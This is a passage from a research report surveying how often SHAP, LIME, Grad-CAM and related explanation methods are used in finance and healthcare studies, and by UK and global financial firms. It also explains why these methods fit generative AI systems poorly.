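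In that sample, 21 of the 37 uses of post hoc explanation involved methods that work only for a particular type of model, and 14 of those 21 were for multi-layer neural networks. The other 16 involved general methods, which can be applied to any model. Only five articles used general feature relevance methods, the category that includes SHAP, and five used simplification methods, which include LIME. Both figures are far below SHAP's 27 entries in the larger review, partly because the sample stops in 2021 and draws on selected outlets.

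### Public loan files and banks' own data

Neither Černevičienė and Kabašinskas nor the review of 60 articles counts how many studies used public loan data and how many used a bank's own records. The 60-article review comes closest, reporting that 32 articles proposed a model and applied it to real market data, which can mean public files, company records or both. Eighteen ran experiments, and only two were case studies, one of a large German bank introducing an AI system for credit risk decisions.

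Individual studies use both kinds of source. Hadi Misheva and colleagues used records from Lending Club, and at least five entries in the larger review concern lending between individuals on such platforms. Another study predicted defaults on unsecured consumer loans from what the reviewers call a unique data set. Researchers can compare methods on the same public file, but it seldom contains everything a bank knows about its customers. Explanations that seem sensible with 20 well-documented inputs may be much harder to read when a bank has several hundred.

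### Reviews that give only a ranking

Two more recent reviews rank SHAP and LIME first but do not report by how much. Wang (2025) reviewed 310 Scopus articles from 2018 to 2024 and found that SHAP and LIME were the most frequent methods in finance. Wang attributes their popularity to their adaptability, clarity and ability to work with many kinds of predictive model. Only a few of the articles had fairness as a main goal.

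Sailer (2026) examined 35 uses of explainable AI in finance and recorded which method researchers had applied to each business problem. SHAP and LIME were the most common methods in credit risk management, market forecasting and fraud detection. Their lead is broader than in the counts above, especially for fraud, where those counts include one SHAP entry out of ten and none for LIME. Either researchers have since moved towards SHAP and LIME, as the trend up to 2021 would suggest, or the two samples differ. With 35 cases spread across at least three tasks, a few papers could determine the ranking for any one task.

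*Explainable artificial intelligence in finance* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a different technique, topic modelling, in which software groups articles by their wording. One of the topics it found centres on SHAP and LIME. This shows that many papers discuss the two methods, but not how many researchers used them.

### The review that puts attention first

Mohsin and Nasim (2025), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, report a different order, with attention mechanisms, feature importance and SHAP as the most frequent methods. They searched Scopus for English-language work published since 2015, narrowed the 6,086 results to 323, and studied 30 closely.

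The list of 30 papers shows a much wider gap than this ranking suggests. Fifteen entries list attention as an explanation method, five list SHAP, four feature importance, four rules and two LIME. None lists counterfactuals, although Mohsin and Nasim write that fraud detection models depend heavily on them.

The list also contains errors. Two papers appear twice, so there are 28 distinct papers, of which 14 used attention. One of the duplicates, a 2015 paper on decision forests for credit risk, is listed once under SHAP and once under rules and decision trees. Lundberg and Lee did not publish SHAP until 2017, so the SHAP entry is wrong, and removing it leaves SHAP with four of the 28 papers. Another paper dates from 2014, before the search period began. A paper by Green and Chen tested how people use risk scores for criminal defendants and is not about finance. The percentages for each financial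 task would fit a total of 34 papers, but the list has 30 entries.

Udo Schlegel (2025), a researcher at the University of Konstanz, published a peer review of the paper in May 2025. He called its topic timely and its initial search ambitious, but objected that it did not clearly explain how the results were narrowed to 30 papers. He also found little analysis of each study's contributions or shortcomings, and thought the discussion of challenges was too brief.

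Schlegel also pointed out that Mohsin and Nasim had wrongly classed Integrated Gradients, a feature attribution method for neural networks, as one that works on any model. It needs the model's gradients, so it cannot explain a decision tree, whose output changes in jumps. He listed missing literature too, including a survey of explanations for time series that he had co-written. His objection to how they selected papers matters most for the ranking, because a list of 30 papers can show which methods lead only if the selection did not favour some of them.

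Mohsin and Nasim's selection favoured attention. Their search terms included "attention mechanism" alongside SHAP and LIME, so a forecasting paper could qualify because its network had an attention layer, even if the researchers had added the layer to improve accuracy. Černevičienė and Kabašinskas instead required a term such as "explainable AI" or "interpretability" among the keywords. Mohsin and Nasim also kept only papers with at least 50 citations, which favours older work.

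The measures listed for the attention papers cover accuracy, investment returns or computing time, but not the quality of the explanation. This fits the suspicion that many of these researchers used attention mainly to improve predictions. The presence of attention in a paper is therefore weak evidence that anyone used it to explain a decision.

### Where the reviews agree and where they differ

Every review that ranks individual methods places SHAP among the leaders, and none reports counterfactuals as common. The reviews disagree on LIME, which Wang and Sailer rank with SHAP but which has only five of the 137 entries in the largest count and two of 30 in the list by Mohsin and Nasim. Researchers often run LIME alongside SHAP, so LIME will appear more often in reviews that count every method in a paper than in those that give each paper one label.

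The reviewers also classify the same papers differently. At least seven papers appear in both the list of 137 and the list of 30, and the labels differ for four of them. One describes a system that automates decisions on loan applications. Černevičienė and Kabašinskas class it as rule-based, while Mohsin and Nasim record SHAP and a type of plot that shows how a prediction changes with one input. Another paper, which uses TreeSHAP to group borrowers with similar financial characteristics, is classed as SHAP in one list and as simplification in the other.

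The reviews disagree most about attention. One has three times as many entries for attention as for SHAP, while Černevičienė and Kabašinskas give attention no category of its own. They filed at least three attention papers under feature importance, including one on corporate credit ratings and one on an investment strategy. Even if all 17 of their feature importance entries were attention papers, attention would still have fewer entries than SHAP in their review.

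Separating the papers by task removes much of the conflict. Of the 12 papers on trading and time series in the list by Mohsin and Nasim, 11 used attention, mostly in networks that read a sequence of past prices. Of the nine distinct papers on credit, one used attention and four are recorded as using SHAP. Attention may well lead in research on forecasting share prices with deep networks, but it does not appear to rival SHAP in research on lending in either list.

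## What the counts measure and why the same few methods lead

The finance review that ranked attention first included "attention mechanism" in its search terms. Every review involves choices like this, and they shift the percentages. SHAP leads on tabular data and Grad-CAM leads on images under most of these choices, but the size of each lead depends on them much more, because the usual figures leave out researchers who offered no explanation and those who used an interpretable model without calling it explainable AI.

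### How a review arrives at a count

Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues (2025) followed the usual steps in *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics*. They searched three databases for papers from March 2023 to October 2025 that matched a general term such as "explainable AI", a biomedical term such as "medical imaging", and one of five further terms: SHAP, LIME, attention mechanisms, counterfactual explanations or decision support. The search returned 1,578 records, which screening reduced to 86. Two reviewers then kept the 43 they judged most relevant, and the team counted methods only after this selection.

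A paper that uses SHAP passes the last part of this search by naming its method. A paper that uses only Grad-CAM, or only a scorecard, has to mention one of the other terms. SHAP ranked first and Grad-CAM second, although imaging was the largest subject. Among the 19 distinct imaging studies in the list, 12 used Grad-CAM and seven used SHAP. SHAP's 37% share of these studies is well above its 10% in the dental review and 22% in the cancer imaging review. A search that names SHAP would tend to produce this pattern, though with 19 studies it could also be due to chance.

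Some papers are counted more than once. The list of 43 includes one study of lung scans twice, so it contains 42 distinct papers. The problem is larger when a review accepts other reviews as sources, as *Exploring the Landscape of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Hamida, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) does, because a study can then enter the evidence directly and again through every review that covers it. Separate reviews also share papers (the two finance lists have at least seven in common), so agreement among ten reviews is weaker evidence than ten independent observations. The search terms used by Hamida, Chowdhury and colleagues included "decision trees" but neither SHAP nor LIME, so they favour readable models, while those used by Eshkiki and colleagues favour post hoc methods.

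The choice of denominator can affect a method's share as much as the literature search does. Hettikankanamage, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025), in *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reviewed 44 papers that made predictions from numerical data, in fields from medicine to civil engineering. SHAP appears in 35 of them, LIME in 10, partial dependence plots (charts of how the average prediction changes with one input) in six and permutation importance in four. Nine other methods appear once each. That makes 64 uses in total, so SHAP appears in 80% of the papers but accounts for 55% of the uses. Only the 80% is comparable with the shares of studies that other reviews report.

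The labels also add some noise. One of the nine single-use methods is KernelSHAP, a way of computing SHAP values. Its one use is in a paper that introduced AcME, a faster alternative to SHAP, and used SHAP as the benchmark. That paper adds one to SHAP's total even though its purpose was to offer an alternative.

### Papers with no explanation

Most reviews of explanation methods start from papers that use one. Reviews that select studies by medical subject and then record whether each one explained its model give a better measure of how common the methods are across a field.

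| Subject | Studies | Studies with any explanation | Most common method | Share of studies with an explanation | Share of all studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours on MRI scans | 213 | 40 (19%) | No full count | – | – |
| Oral cancer in photographs | 127 | 47 (37%) | Grad-CAM (31 studies) | 66% | 24% |
| Healthy lifestyle data | 65 | 22 (34%) | SHAP (21 studies) | 95% | 32% |
| Palliative care | 121 | 61 (50%) | Feature importance (45 studies) | 74% | 37% |

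In *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, 31 studies use Grad-CAM, which is two-thirds of those with an explanation and a quarter of all the studies reviewed. Whether most researchers use Grad-CAM therefore depends on whether the count includes studies without an explanation. The difference is larger in *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, where SHAP's share falls from nearly all studies with an explanation to about a third of all studies.

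The lowest rate is for brain tumours. Of the 213 studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, 130 explicitly had no explanation component and another 43 did not address the matter. The task may be part of the reason. In 75 of the studies, the model only had to outline the tumour. Although an outline does not show why the model chose that area, it already shows where the model found the tumour, so some researchers may have thought a heatmap would add little.

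*Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 121 studies of machine learning in end-of-life care, found without using any explainability search terms. Sixty-one of them had some form of explanation. Feature importance rankings appear in 45, SHAP in nine, counterfactuals in three and LIME in one. SHAP therefore appears in 7% of the 121 studies, compared with 54% and 58% in the general healthcare reviews, which searched for explainable AI.

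This sample also shows the use of readable models more clearly. Of the 61 studies with an explanation, 23 used a readable model, such as a logistic regression or a decision tree, as their main or comparison model. Eleven more used readable models without presenting this as explainability, and Zaidi and colleagues counted them among the 60 studies with no explanation. Counting those eleven as explained would raise the share of studies with an explanation from 50% to 60%, and the number with a readable model to 34, nearly four times the number with SHAP.

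A search for "explainable AI" would probably miss most of those eleven. The gap is probably wider in lending, where the scorecard is an old and ordinary tool and a researcher who improves one has little reason to call it explainable AI. The largest finance review included only papers with an explainability keyword, and readable models still appeared as often as SHAP, so their true share is probably higher than that review suggests.

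### The same lead in other fields

The cross-sector review by Hettikankanamage and colleagues used general search phrases such as "interpretable machine learning" that did not name any method, and SHAP still appears in 35 of its 44 papers. SHAP's lead on tabular data is therefore not just a result of searching for it by name.

Hettikankanamage and colleagues excluded papers whose only explanation was an image heatmap, so their figures don't measure how often Grad-CAM is used. They also dropped 108 of 152 eligible papers because the journals were not in the top quarter of a ranking. The remaining papers date from 2017 to 2023, and the searches covered two databases, neither specifically medical.

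The 35 papers that use SHAP include all eight healthcare papers, all six energy papers and seven of the ten civil engineering papers, but only two of the five finance papers. Five papers are too few to support a conclusion, though the low figure fits SHAP's smaller lead in the finance reviews. The civil engineering papers apply SHAP to models of soil liquefaction in earthquakes, wind pressure on low buildings and the ways flat concrete slabs fail, where no patient or loan applicant receives an explanation. If researchers choose SHAP as readily for concrete as for patients, the reasons are probably general, and its popularity in medicine is weak evidence that it meets any special need of doctors.

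### Why SHAP and Grad-CAM lead

The best-supported reason the same few methods lead is that a method has to fit the model and the data. In the oral cancer review, 115 of the 127 studies used convolutional networks, which Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM to explain. On tabular data, researchers often pair SHAP with tree-based models. Ghasemi and colleagues found that none of the 13 breast cancer studies with SHAP applied it to a deep network, and nine used XGBoost. In the cross-sector review, 19 of the 35 SHAP papers used XGBoost and eight used random forests. TreeSHAP computes SHAP values quickly for such models.

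But LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots also work on boosted tree models, so compatibility alone cannot explain why SHAP is so far ahead of them. Among 121 palliative care studies, for example, 45 used random forests and 36 used boosted trees. TreeSHAP can handle both, yet only nine studies used SHAP. Most used a plain feature importance ranking, which tree software typically produces anyway. The age of the papers is unlikely to fully explain the low use of SHAP, since 84 of the studies date from 2021 or later.

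Free software probably helps explain why these methods lead, though the evidence is circumstantial. XGBoost has TreeSHAP built in, so a researcher who has trained a model with it can get SHAP values with very little extra code. Lifestyle researchers typically plotted 20 inputs, which is the default in the SHAP package's summary plot. This suggests that many of them kept the standard chart. LIME is also free, so free software can't explain why SHAP is ahead of it. SHAP may lead because one package gives both a chart for a single case and a ranking of inputs for the whole data set, while LIME explains one case at a time.

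Journal referees' expectations are harder to determine. In the brain tumour review, explainability is one of eight items on a quality checklist adapted partly from CLAIM, a reporting guideline for AI in medical imaging. A study gets a "yes" for having an explanation, whether or not anyone tested it. If referees judge papers the same way, the easiest way to satisfy them is to add a familiar chart. But all 213 studies in the review had passed peer review, and about four in five had no explanation, so referees in this field may prefer to see one but do not insist on it.

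The last possible explanation is imitation, in which researchers repeat an approach that has already led to publication. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, documented this for papers that use NHANES, a free US survey of health and nutrition. They found 341 papers that link one factor, such as vitamin D in the blood, to one health condition. An average of four a year came out between 2014 and 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. One research group submitted two papers on the same body shape index, each about a different condition, to two journals at once, and both journals accepted.

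Mass production of this kind gives unreliable results. If researchers test enough factors, some will appear to matter by chance. Suchak and colleagues took 28 papers that each linked a different factor to depression, treated them as 28 tests on one data set and corrected for the number of tests. Only 13 of the links remained statistically significant. Free tools make the work quick, and the paper lists five software libraries that fetch or analyse the survey data.

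The pattern extends beyond one survey. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) compared the number of papers on each of 36 health data sources with a forecast from its earlier trend. Nine sources far exceeded the forecast, including NHANES, UK Biobank and MIMIC, a collection of US intensive care records. Papers on the nine rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, which is 11,577 more than the forecast. Titles also became more alike. For one US database of death records and other health statistics, the share of titles containing "trends" rose from 20% to 69%. Spick and colleagues suspect AI-assisted templates and paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to people who want to be named as authors.

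Most of the NHANES papers that Suchak and colleagues found used odds ratios, a traditional measure of how strongly a factor is associated with a disease. Spick and colleagues counted papers by data source, not by method. There is good evidence that researchers mass-produce papers from public health data, but much less that these papers typically include SHAP charts, since neither study is about SHAP.

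Some signs suggest that researchers follow a common recipe. Nearly all the lifestyle researchers who explained their models used SHAP, and most presented it in the same two types of chart. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for sepsis patients in intensive care, includes 64 studies with some form of explanation, most often SHAP. Researchers usually presented it as a ranking of inputs for the whole group of patients, and few connected it to a treatment decision. The top inputs were often ones that doctors already watch, such as age, lactate and failing organs. A group ranking is enough to fill a paper's explainability section, but a researcher who wanted to help a doctor at the bedside would presumably use SHAP to explain the individual patient's risk, which it can also do.

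Researchers also copy each other's choice of data. Of the 127 oral cancer studies, 27 used one public collection of 131 photographs of lips and tongues. The collection has no patient identifiers, so researchers could not rule out that the same person appeared in both the training set and the test set.

The surge in formulaic papers cannot be the main cause of SHAP's lead, though, because SHAP was leading before the surge began in late 2022. SHAP was already the most common method in the breast cancer studies up to July 2023 and in the cross-sector papers up to the end of that year, all from highly ranked journals. The surge may since have added to SHAP's numbers, because formulaic papers count the same as careful ones.

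### How often researchers test their explanations

Researchers probably did not pick SHAP or Grad-CAM because it worked best, since few appear to have checked. *What's meant by explainable model* (2023) gives the most detailed count, covering 187 papers that applied explanation methods. Only 35 of them (19%) evaluated the explanations in any way. Of the 152 that did not, 92 used SHAP, 14 used LIME and 13 used a combination of software libraries.

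Of the 35 papers that tested their explanations, ten used SHAP, three used LIME, six compared methods (for example, SHAP with LIME) and 16 used a new evaluation method. About one in ten SHAP papers therefore included a test. The other groups may include a few more, because nine of the 16 papers with new evaluation methods used feature attribution, the type of method SHAP belongs to. Even if those nine and all six comparisons involved SHAP, the rate would be about one in five.

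Researchers who propose their own method have to persuade readers that it works, while those who use SHAP can cite Lundberg and Lee. But Lundberg and Lee's proof doesn't settle which reference data to use, or show whether a nurse or loan officer will understand a SHAP chart.

More recent figures are difficult to compare because reviewers mean different things by a test. Eshkiki and colleagues report that 19 of the 43 papers they reviewed (44%) proposed some form of human-centred validation. This generous category covers whether users can understand the explanation, act on it, trust it, or rely on the model only when it is right. The 19 include a study of plant breeding, one of threats on Telegram and one that used photographs of birds. Imaging had the lowest rate of the main subjects, at four of 20 papers. The rate for health records was three of seven.

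Hettikankanamage and colleagues used a stricter standard, structured tests with users, and found none in their 44 papers, including the eight on healthcare. Several of those papers checked the explanations by calculation, which can show whether two methods agree or how long they take to run, but not whether an engineer or a doctor makes a better decision after seeing the explanation.

The testing rate in dental imaging depends heavily on what counts as a test. Most of the researchers in the dental review checked the heatmap's position, but none tested its faithfulness, so a reviewer could truthfully report a rate of 92% or zero.

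## What financial firms say they use and how they choose

In a 2024 survey, UK financial firms reported using feature importance and SHAP more than any other explanation methods, much as researchers do with tabular data. Large general-purpose AI models then made up about a sixth of the uses they reported. By October 2026, generative AI made up more than half of the systems in the successor survey. SHAP and LIME suit such systems badly, and firms rely mostly on human approval, monitoring and suppliers' assurances instead.

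### The UK survey of 2024

The Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. Three-quarters of the firms used AI, and 81% of those used some explainability method. Feature importance was the most common method, at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%. More than half of firms used three or more methods.

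The 81% is a share of the roughly 89 firms that used AI. The figures for the two individual methods are probably shares of the same 89 firms, but the report is unclear, and they could be shares of the 72 or so firms that used an explanation method.

| If the percentages are shares of | Firms using feature importance | Firms using SHAP | SHAP users among all 118 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI (about 89) | about 64 | about 57 | 48% |
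| Firms using an explanation method (about 72) | about 52 | about 46 | 39% |

Either way, at least half of the firms using AI used SHAP, and many must have used both SHAP and feature importance. If the percentages refer to all firms using AI, at least 55% of those firms used both, because 72 and 64 add up to 55 more than 81. Some of this overlap may arise because a global SHAP chart is itself a feature importance ranking, so a firm with one could reasonably have ticked both boxes.

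These percentages count firms, while literature reviews count papers, so the two are hard to compare. A firm counts as a SHAP user even if it uses SHAP on only one of its systems, and the median firm reported nine uses of AI. If each of nine systems independently had a 10% chance of being explained with SHAP, the chance that the firm used SHAP at least once would be $1-0.9^9$, or 61%, close to the survey's 64%. Most firms could therefore be using SHAP on only a minority of their systems. Large firms have even more opportunities to use it, with a median of 39 uses of AI at large UK banks and 49 at large international banks.

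The mix of models in use makes SHAP a convenient choice. Gradient boosting was the most common model type, with 32% of use cases. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, came second with 10%, closely followed by random forests and decision trees. A bank that relies mainly on tree-based models can use TreeSHAP to produce SHAP charts with little computation.

The survey doesn't show which decisions firms use each method for, so a firm that reports using SHAP may apply it to loan applications, insurance prices or a tool that sorts internal requests. Firms rated 62% of their AI uses as having low materiality, meaning little effect on customers or the business, and 16% as high. Operations and IT had the most uses, at about 22%, compared with 11% for retail banking.

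Explanation methods also did not make firms confident that they understood their AI. Among firms using AI or planning to within three years, 34% said they understood the technology completely and 46% only partially. The Bank of England and FCA attribute the partial understanding largely to models bought from other companies. Transparency and explainability ranked third among non-regulatory obstacles to AI. Of the firms surveyed, 16% called it a large constraint, 38% a medium one and 25% a small one.

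Firms were describing their own practices to their regulators, so they had a reason to appear careful. A firm with one notebook of SHAP charts and a firm that checks every credit model with SHAP would both answer yes. The 81% is best read as the share of AI-using firms that have tried to explain at least some of their models.

### What other surveys add

Explanation methods look less common in a wider sample. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on surveys conducted between October 2025 and January 2026, with funding from the UK's foreign ministry. Of the 340 financial firms that answered the question, half used explainability methods and the other half did not or were unsure. The result does not rank individual methods.

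The UK's 81% covers only firms that use AI, while the Cambridge figure also includes firms that don't. Across all 118 UK firms, the share is about 61%, which narrows the gap. The makeup of the Cambridge sample probably explains part of the rest. More than a third of its firms had at most 50 employees, and more than half of them were fintechs, young companies that sell financial services through technology. Many of the firms also use generative AI, which the familiar methods do little to explain.

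The Cambridge researchers also asked companies that sell AI to the financial sector how skilled their clients were with explainability tools. Of 131 vendors, 14 said their clients had no expertise, 54 said low, 54 moderate and nine high. Many vendors also sell help with AI, so they may underrate their clients. Still, the answers suggest that more firms have an explanation tool than can use it well.

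Of the regulators who answered, 56% listed model opacity among their main risks, compared with 37% of financial firms. Nearly four in five regulators called explainability important or critical to their objectives, but most of them considered it one factor among several.

Evidence from European banks concerns a narrower use, in internal ratings-based (IRB) models. Banks use these models to estimate the risk of their own loans, and so how much capital they must hold against losses. In 2023 the European Banking Authority, which writes common rules for EU bank supervision, published *Machine Learning for IRB Models*, a follow-up to its consultation on machine learning.

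The consulting firm Deloitte summarises the answers in *Adoption of advanced machine learning techniques for IRB models*. Shapley values were the most common at 40%, followed by fuller documentation at 28%, graphical tools at 20% and sensitivity analysis, which tests how the output changes when an input does, at 8%. Deloitte presents these as percentages of 14 respondents, but 40% of 14 would be 5.6 respondents.

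The percentages fit a total of 25 mentions: ten of Shapley values, seven of documentation, five of graphical tools, two of sensitivity analysis and one unidentified. If the ten mentions of Shapley values came from different respondents, 71% of the 14 respondents named them, not 40%, which would bring the European result close to the UK one. But the sample is small, and the respondents to the consultation had chosen to comment on machine learning.

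*Survey Report on Machine Learning Uses in Credit Risk and AML Applications*, by the Institute of International Finance (IIF) and EY, draws on answers from 43 institutions in 2022, including some of the world's largest banks as well as smaller regional banks and insurers. It covers credit risk and money-laundering detection separately, a useful distinction that the UK percentages for explanation methods do not make. The IIF represents the industry, and EY audits and advises financial companies, so both benefit from a picture of banks managing their models well.

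### The move to generative and bought-in systems

The Bank of England and FCA published the fourth UK survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). Of the 196 firms, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024. Firms chose whether to take part, and the regulators caution that differences in respondents and scope limit direct comparisons.

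Generative AI accounted for 56% of the systems that firms reported. In 2024 the nearest category, foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks), accounted for 17% of use cases. The definitions differ, so the exact increase is uncertain, but the share almost certainly rose. Operations and IT remained the largest area, with about 31% of systems.

Third parties also supplied 39% of all systems in 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, up from 35%. A bank that buys a system may be unable to run some explanation methods on it. The supplier may not disclose the decision trees that TreeSHAP has to read, and it may charge for each of the thousands of queries that KernelSHAP and LIME need. The bank may also see only a few raw inputs if the supplier's software combines them with other data before the model makes its prediction.

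凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that cites the Financial Times, reports that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their third-party systems, while 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety. DIGIT reports that 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on adopting third-party AI.

Neither article gives figures for individual explanation methods. Assuming the 2024 ranking still holds would be risky, because feature importance and SHAP could remain the usual tools for boosted trees while applying to a shrinking share of the models firms run.

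### Why SHAP and LIME carry over poorly to generative models

SHAP divides one number among a fixed list of inputs, so it suits loan models and some uses of language models. For example, if a bank asks a language model whether a customer's message is a complaint, SHAP or LIME can show which words raised the probability of a "yes".

A drafted reply to the customer is harder to explain. The model writes it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written. There is no single prediction to divide up. A developer can create one by using the probability of the whole reply:

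$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_t \log P(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the reply and $y_t$ is its $t$-th token. The sum of the tokens' log probabilities is the log probability of the whole reply. SHAP can divide this sum among the parts of the prompt, but the result explains why the model chose this particular wording. "We will refund your fee" and "Your fee will be refunded" mean the same thing but can have quite different probabilities. The bank would usually rather know why the model offered a refund at all.

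Missing inputs are also hard to represent in text. In the loan example, SHAP could replace an applicant's income with the incomes of other applicants, but the seventh word of a letter has no comparable set of ordinary values. Software can delete the word, but deleting "not" from "I did not agree to this charge" reverses the customer's meaning. LIME also explains text by removing words, so it has the same problem. The attribution then depends heavily on how the model reacts to sentences no customer wrote.

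Long prompts also take a lot of computation to explain. A prompt of 1,000 words has $2^{1000}$ possible groups of words, a number with 302 digits. Sampling avoids calculating them all, but even 2,000 samples require running a large model 2,000 times to explain one reply. TreeSHAP's shortcut doesn't apply because language models are not tree models. Many systems also choose some tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies, each needing its own explanation.

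Some of these difficulties are smaller when the inputs are whole documents and the question has a short answer. For example, an assistant might read a loan file and report the applicant's income, which the payslip and the application form both give as £30,000. Suppose it gives this answer with probability 0.9 when it is given either document or both, and 0.1 when it is given neither. With two inputs, there are only four cases to run.

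| Documents the model sees | Probability of answering £30,000 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Payslip only | 0.9 |
| Application form only | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 |

If the payslip comes first, it adds 0.8 and the form adds nothing. If the form comes first, the opposite happens. SHAP averages the two orders and credits each document with 0.4, which is sensible. A simpler test that removes one document at a time would score both at zero, because the remaining document still adds the full 0.8.

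Shapley values can show which documents a generative AI system's answer depended on. But a loan officer who wants to know whether the income in the answer is correct needs to see the payslip, and a link to the relevant line would be quicker than a chart of each document's Shapley value. Neither would show whether the figure on the payslip is genuine. A summary that draws on dozens of facts from a file would need a separate Shapley calculation for each fact.

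A language model can also give reasons for its own answer in ordinary English, which is tempting for staff without technical training because the reasons are easy to read. But the reasons are more text generated by the same model, and they may not describe how it reached the answer. An additive model's points do, because the model adds them up to get its answer.

### What firms do with generative AI instead

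Firms mostly deal with the gap by limiting what the systems may do. DIGIT reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the 2026 survey had AI agents, and the same share used agents to support human decisions. Of the firms surveyed, 46% used agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% used agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and complete actions in real time with little human involvement.

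At most 9% of firms used agents, or expected to within the next year, for tasks such as making payments, executing trades or approving outcomes for customers. 凤凰网 names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the institutions that do not let AI decide trades on its own. Generative AI models may now outnumber older models without yet having replaced them in the decisions where an explanation matters most.

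Staff at banks and their supervisors described the same caution in workshops for Project Noor. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, is developing Noor with authorities in Hong Kong and the UK to give supervisors their own tools for examining banks' AI models. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance report, Bénédicte Nolens and Jack Lee, who work on the project, write that participants had little appetite for generative AI or agents in high-stakes uses. Banks were holding back partly because some supervisors had not yet issued detailed guidance on these models.

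If reviewers see only a fluent summary, human approval may catch no more mistakes than having no review. Participants in the workshops wanted explanation tools to give risk officers enough technical information to make their oversight more than a formality. Many generative systems still don't provide that information.

The other controls are general. In the 2026 UK survey, 94% of firms that completed the full questionnaire had a firm-wide AI policy, set of principles or standard. Only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar proportions reported periodic reviews and testing for data leaks. Writing a policy takes less work than running tests, and a policy can cover a system that nobody in the firm can explain. Testing a generative system's answers against known cases can show how often it is wrong, but doesn't explain a particular answer. For an assistant that summarises documents,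 the error rate may be more useful than an explanation.

### How firms choose a method

There is little direct evidence on why firms pick one explanation method over another. The most useful material comes from consultation replies, workshops and roundtables, where bank staff and supervisors discuss models and approval more than SHAP or LIME. It suggests that firms choose the model first, and that this choice often determines the explanation method.

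FBF's *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* reports that members of the French Banking Federation did not use sophisticated machine learning for capital calculations, though some used simpler models such as logistic regression. The federation said that sophisticated models are hard to interpret and put into operation, and that banks were unsure what the regulator would accept. A bank that uses logistic regression can interpret the model directly and has less need for SHAP.

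Poor accuracy can lead a bank to consider a less interpretable model. One member was considering a random forest for its cure score, an estimate of whether a borrower in default will return to normal payments, because logistic regression and a decision tree had performed poorly. If the bank adopts the forest, it will need a post hoc explanation method, and TreeSHAP would be an obvious candidate.

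Banks can also use complex models without using them to produce the final figure. Another reply to the same consultation, also titled *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, describes firms that use machine learning to select variables and to benchmark. To select variables, a firm typically trains boosted trees on several hundred candidate inputs, ranks the inputs by importance, and puts the best few into a readable model. For benchmarking, a validator (someone who checks a model independently of its developers) can train a complex model on the same data. If the complex model predicts much better, the simple one is missing something, such as the interaction between income and debt in the loan example.

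The use of explanation methods in model development may help explain why feature importance came ahead of SHAP in 2024. A developer choosing 20 inputs from 300 needs a global ranking, not an explanation for an individual customer. Because developers can use these methods internally, some firms counted as users may never have shown an explanation to anyone outside the modelling team.

The reply gives two examples that go further: one firm had a machine learning component in an approved rating system for companies, and another used a model to assess the text of large companies' annual reports as part of their credit ratings. A complex component can therefore be approved, at least as part of a larger system. The second firm would need an explanation method that works on text, because a SHAP chart of financial ratios would not explain how the model assessed an annual report.

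Professional guidance follows a similar division. CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, recommends readable models such as decision trees and linear regression for basic credit decisions and strict compliance audits, and post hoc methods for neural networks and boosted trees in uses such as trading and detecting complex fraud. The 2024 survey suggests that firms may not follow this division closely, since gradient boosting was the most common model type and high-materiality uses were concentrated in general insurance, retail banking, and risk and compliance.

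Once a firm has chosen a complex model, software and speed affect which explanation method it uses. A bank that already uses XGBoost gets TreeSHAP with it, while LIME requires another package and a choice of settings. Speed matters more in fraud detection, a use that a third of firms in the 2024 survey reported, because a bank has to approve or block a card payment almost at once. The delays Psychoula and colleagues measured for SHAP would be too long to explain a payment before the bank decides on it, but might be acceptable to an investigator reviewing a few blocked payments the next day.

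The method also has to satisfy the people who check models. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), which covers meetings with regulated firms in late 2025, reports that cautious risk departments and traditional validation methods were slowing the introduction of AI. It also reports calls for supervisors to update what they expect on testing and outcomes. Validators used to logistic regression have well-established tests for it, but for a new explanation method they would first have to decide what counts as a good result.

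Firms also have no common standard to follow. Some participants in the Noor workshops thought the use of explanation methods was fairly mature, but practices still varied and supervisors lacked a shared vocabulary for discussing them. A developer therefore has a good reason to choose SHAP even if another method would fit the task better, because validators have probably seen it before and a familiar chart is easier to defend. This is an inference from the workshops and the roundtables, since no participant in either is on record as choosing SHAP for that reason.

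Firms should also consider who will read the explanation when they choose a method, but there is less sign that they do. A ranking or a SHAP summary plot serves developers and validators reasonably well, but a refused applicant needs a counterfactual or a short list of reasons. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance argues that existing methods require technical expertise that finance specialists and customers may not have. Counterfactuals require the least expertise to read, but they are not among the methods that the Bank of England and FCA name as the most popular in 2024.

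## What hospitals, device makers and clinicians use and prefer

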